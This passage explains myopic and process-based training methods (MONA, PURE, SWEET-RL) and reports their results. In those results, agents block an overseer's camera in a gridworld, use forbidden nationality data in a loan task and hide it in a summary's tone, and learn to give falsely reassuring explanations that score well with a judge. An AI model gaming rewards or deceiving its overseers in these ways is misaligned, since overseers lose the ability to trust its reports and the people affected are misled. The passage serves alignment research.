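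Judging steps can also lower performance. A MONA agent doesn't learn strategies whose merits the overseer can't foresee, and some of those strategies are excellent. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder. In 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, but thought it might become necessary for much more capable ones. Lower reward isn't always a drawback, however. In the loan task, the ordinary agent scored higher because it used information it was supposed to ignore.

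*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) returned to the gridworld with the camera and showed how large the loss can be with an imperfect overseer. In the data released with the original work, an ordinarily trained neural network blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases. A network trained with MONA and a perfect overseer never did, and it behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned to recognise good and bad behaviour from examples. The best resulting agent still never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

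Heath attributes this to too little training. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The absence of cheating isn't very reassuring, because an agent that rarely completes the task has hardly begun to learn what works.

The objection most relevant to honesty is that an agent can learn to please the overseer. MONA removes the incentive to set up a trick for later, but not the incentive to make a single step look good. If the overseer finds a falsely reassuring explanation slightly clearer than the truth and scores it 1.1 instead of 1, the agent learns to give the false one. The incentive to cheat over several steps can also return if approval depends on results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval of a summary on how well a frozen copy of the decision-maker did with it. The agent went back to hiding nationality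 in the summary's tone, because the frozen copy responded to that tone.

The way a designer combines step scores also matters. PURE, another method in Zhang's survey, addresses the problem that an agent can raise a sum of scores by adding safe steps. Suppose the judge gives each honest sentence 0.9 and a lie 0.1. Three honest sentences total 2.7, while ten honest sentences and a lie total 9.1. PURE uses the lowest score instead of the sum, so the honest conversation gets 0.9 and the one with the lie gets 0.1. This suits a constraint like honesty, where honest sentences shouldn't make up for a lie.

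Methods differ in who gives the scores. Some use the model being trained as its own judge, and Zhang warns that it may overrate its own steps. SWEET-RL instead trains a separate judge that sees information the agent doesn't have, such as the correct answer. For the consent agent, a judge with the patient's full file could mark "the risk is 1%" as false even if the agent had only the leaflet. The reply that nobody has died of the operation this year would be harder to judge, because it is true and the judge would have to understand what the patient was asking.
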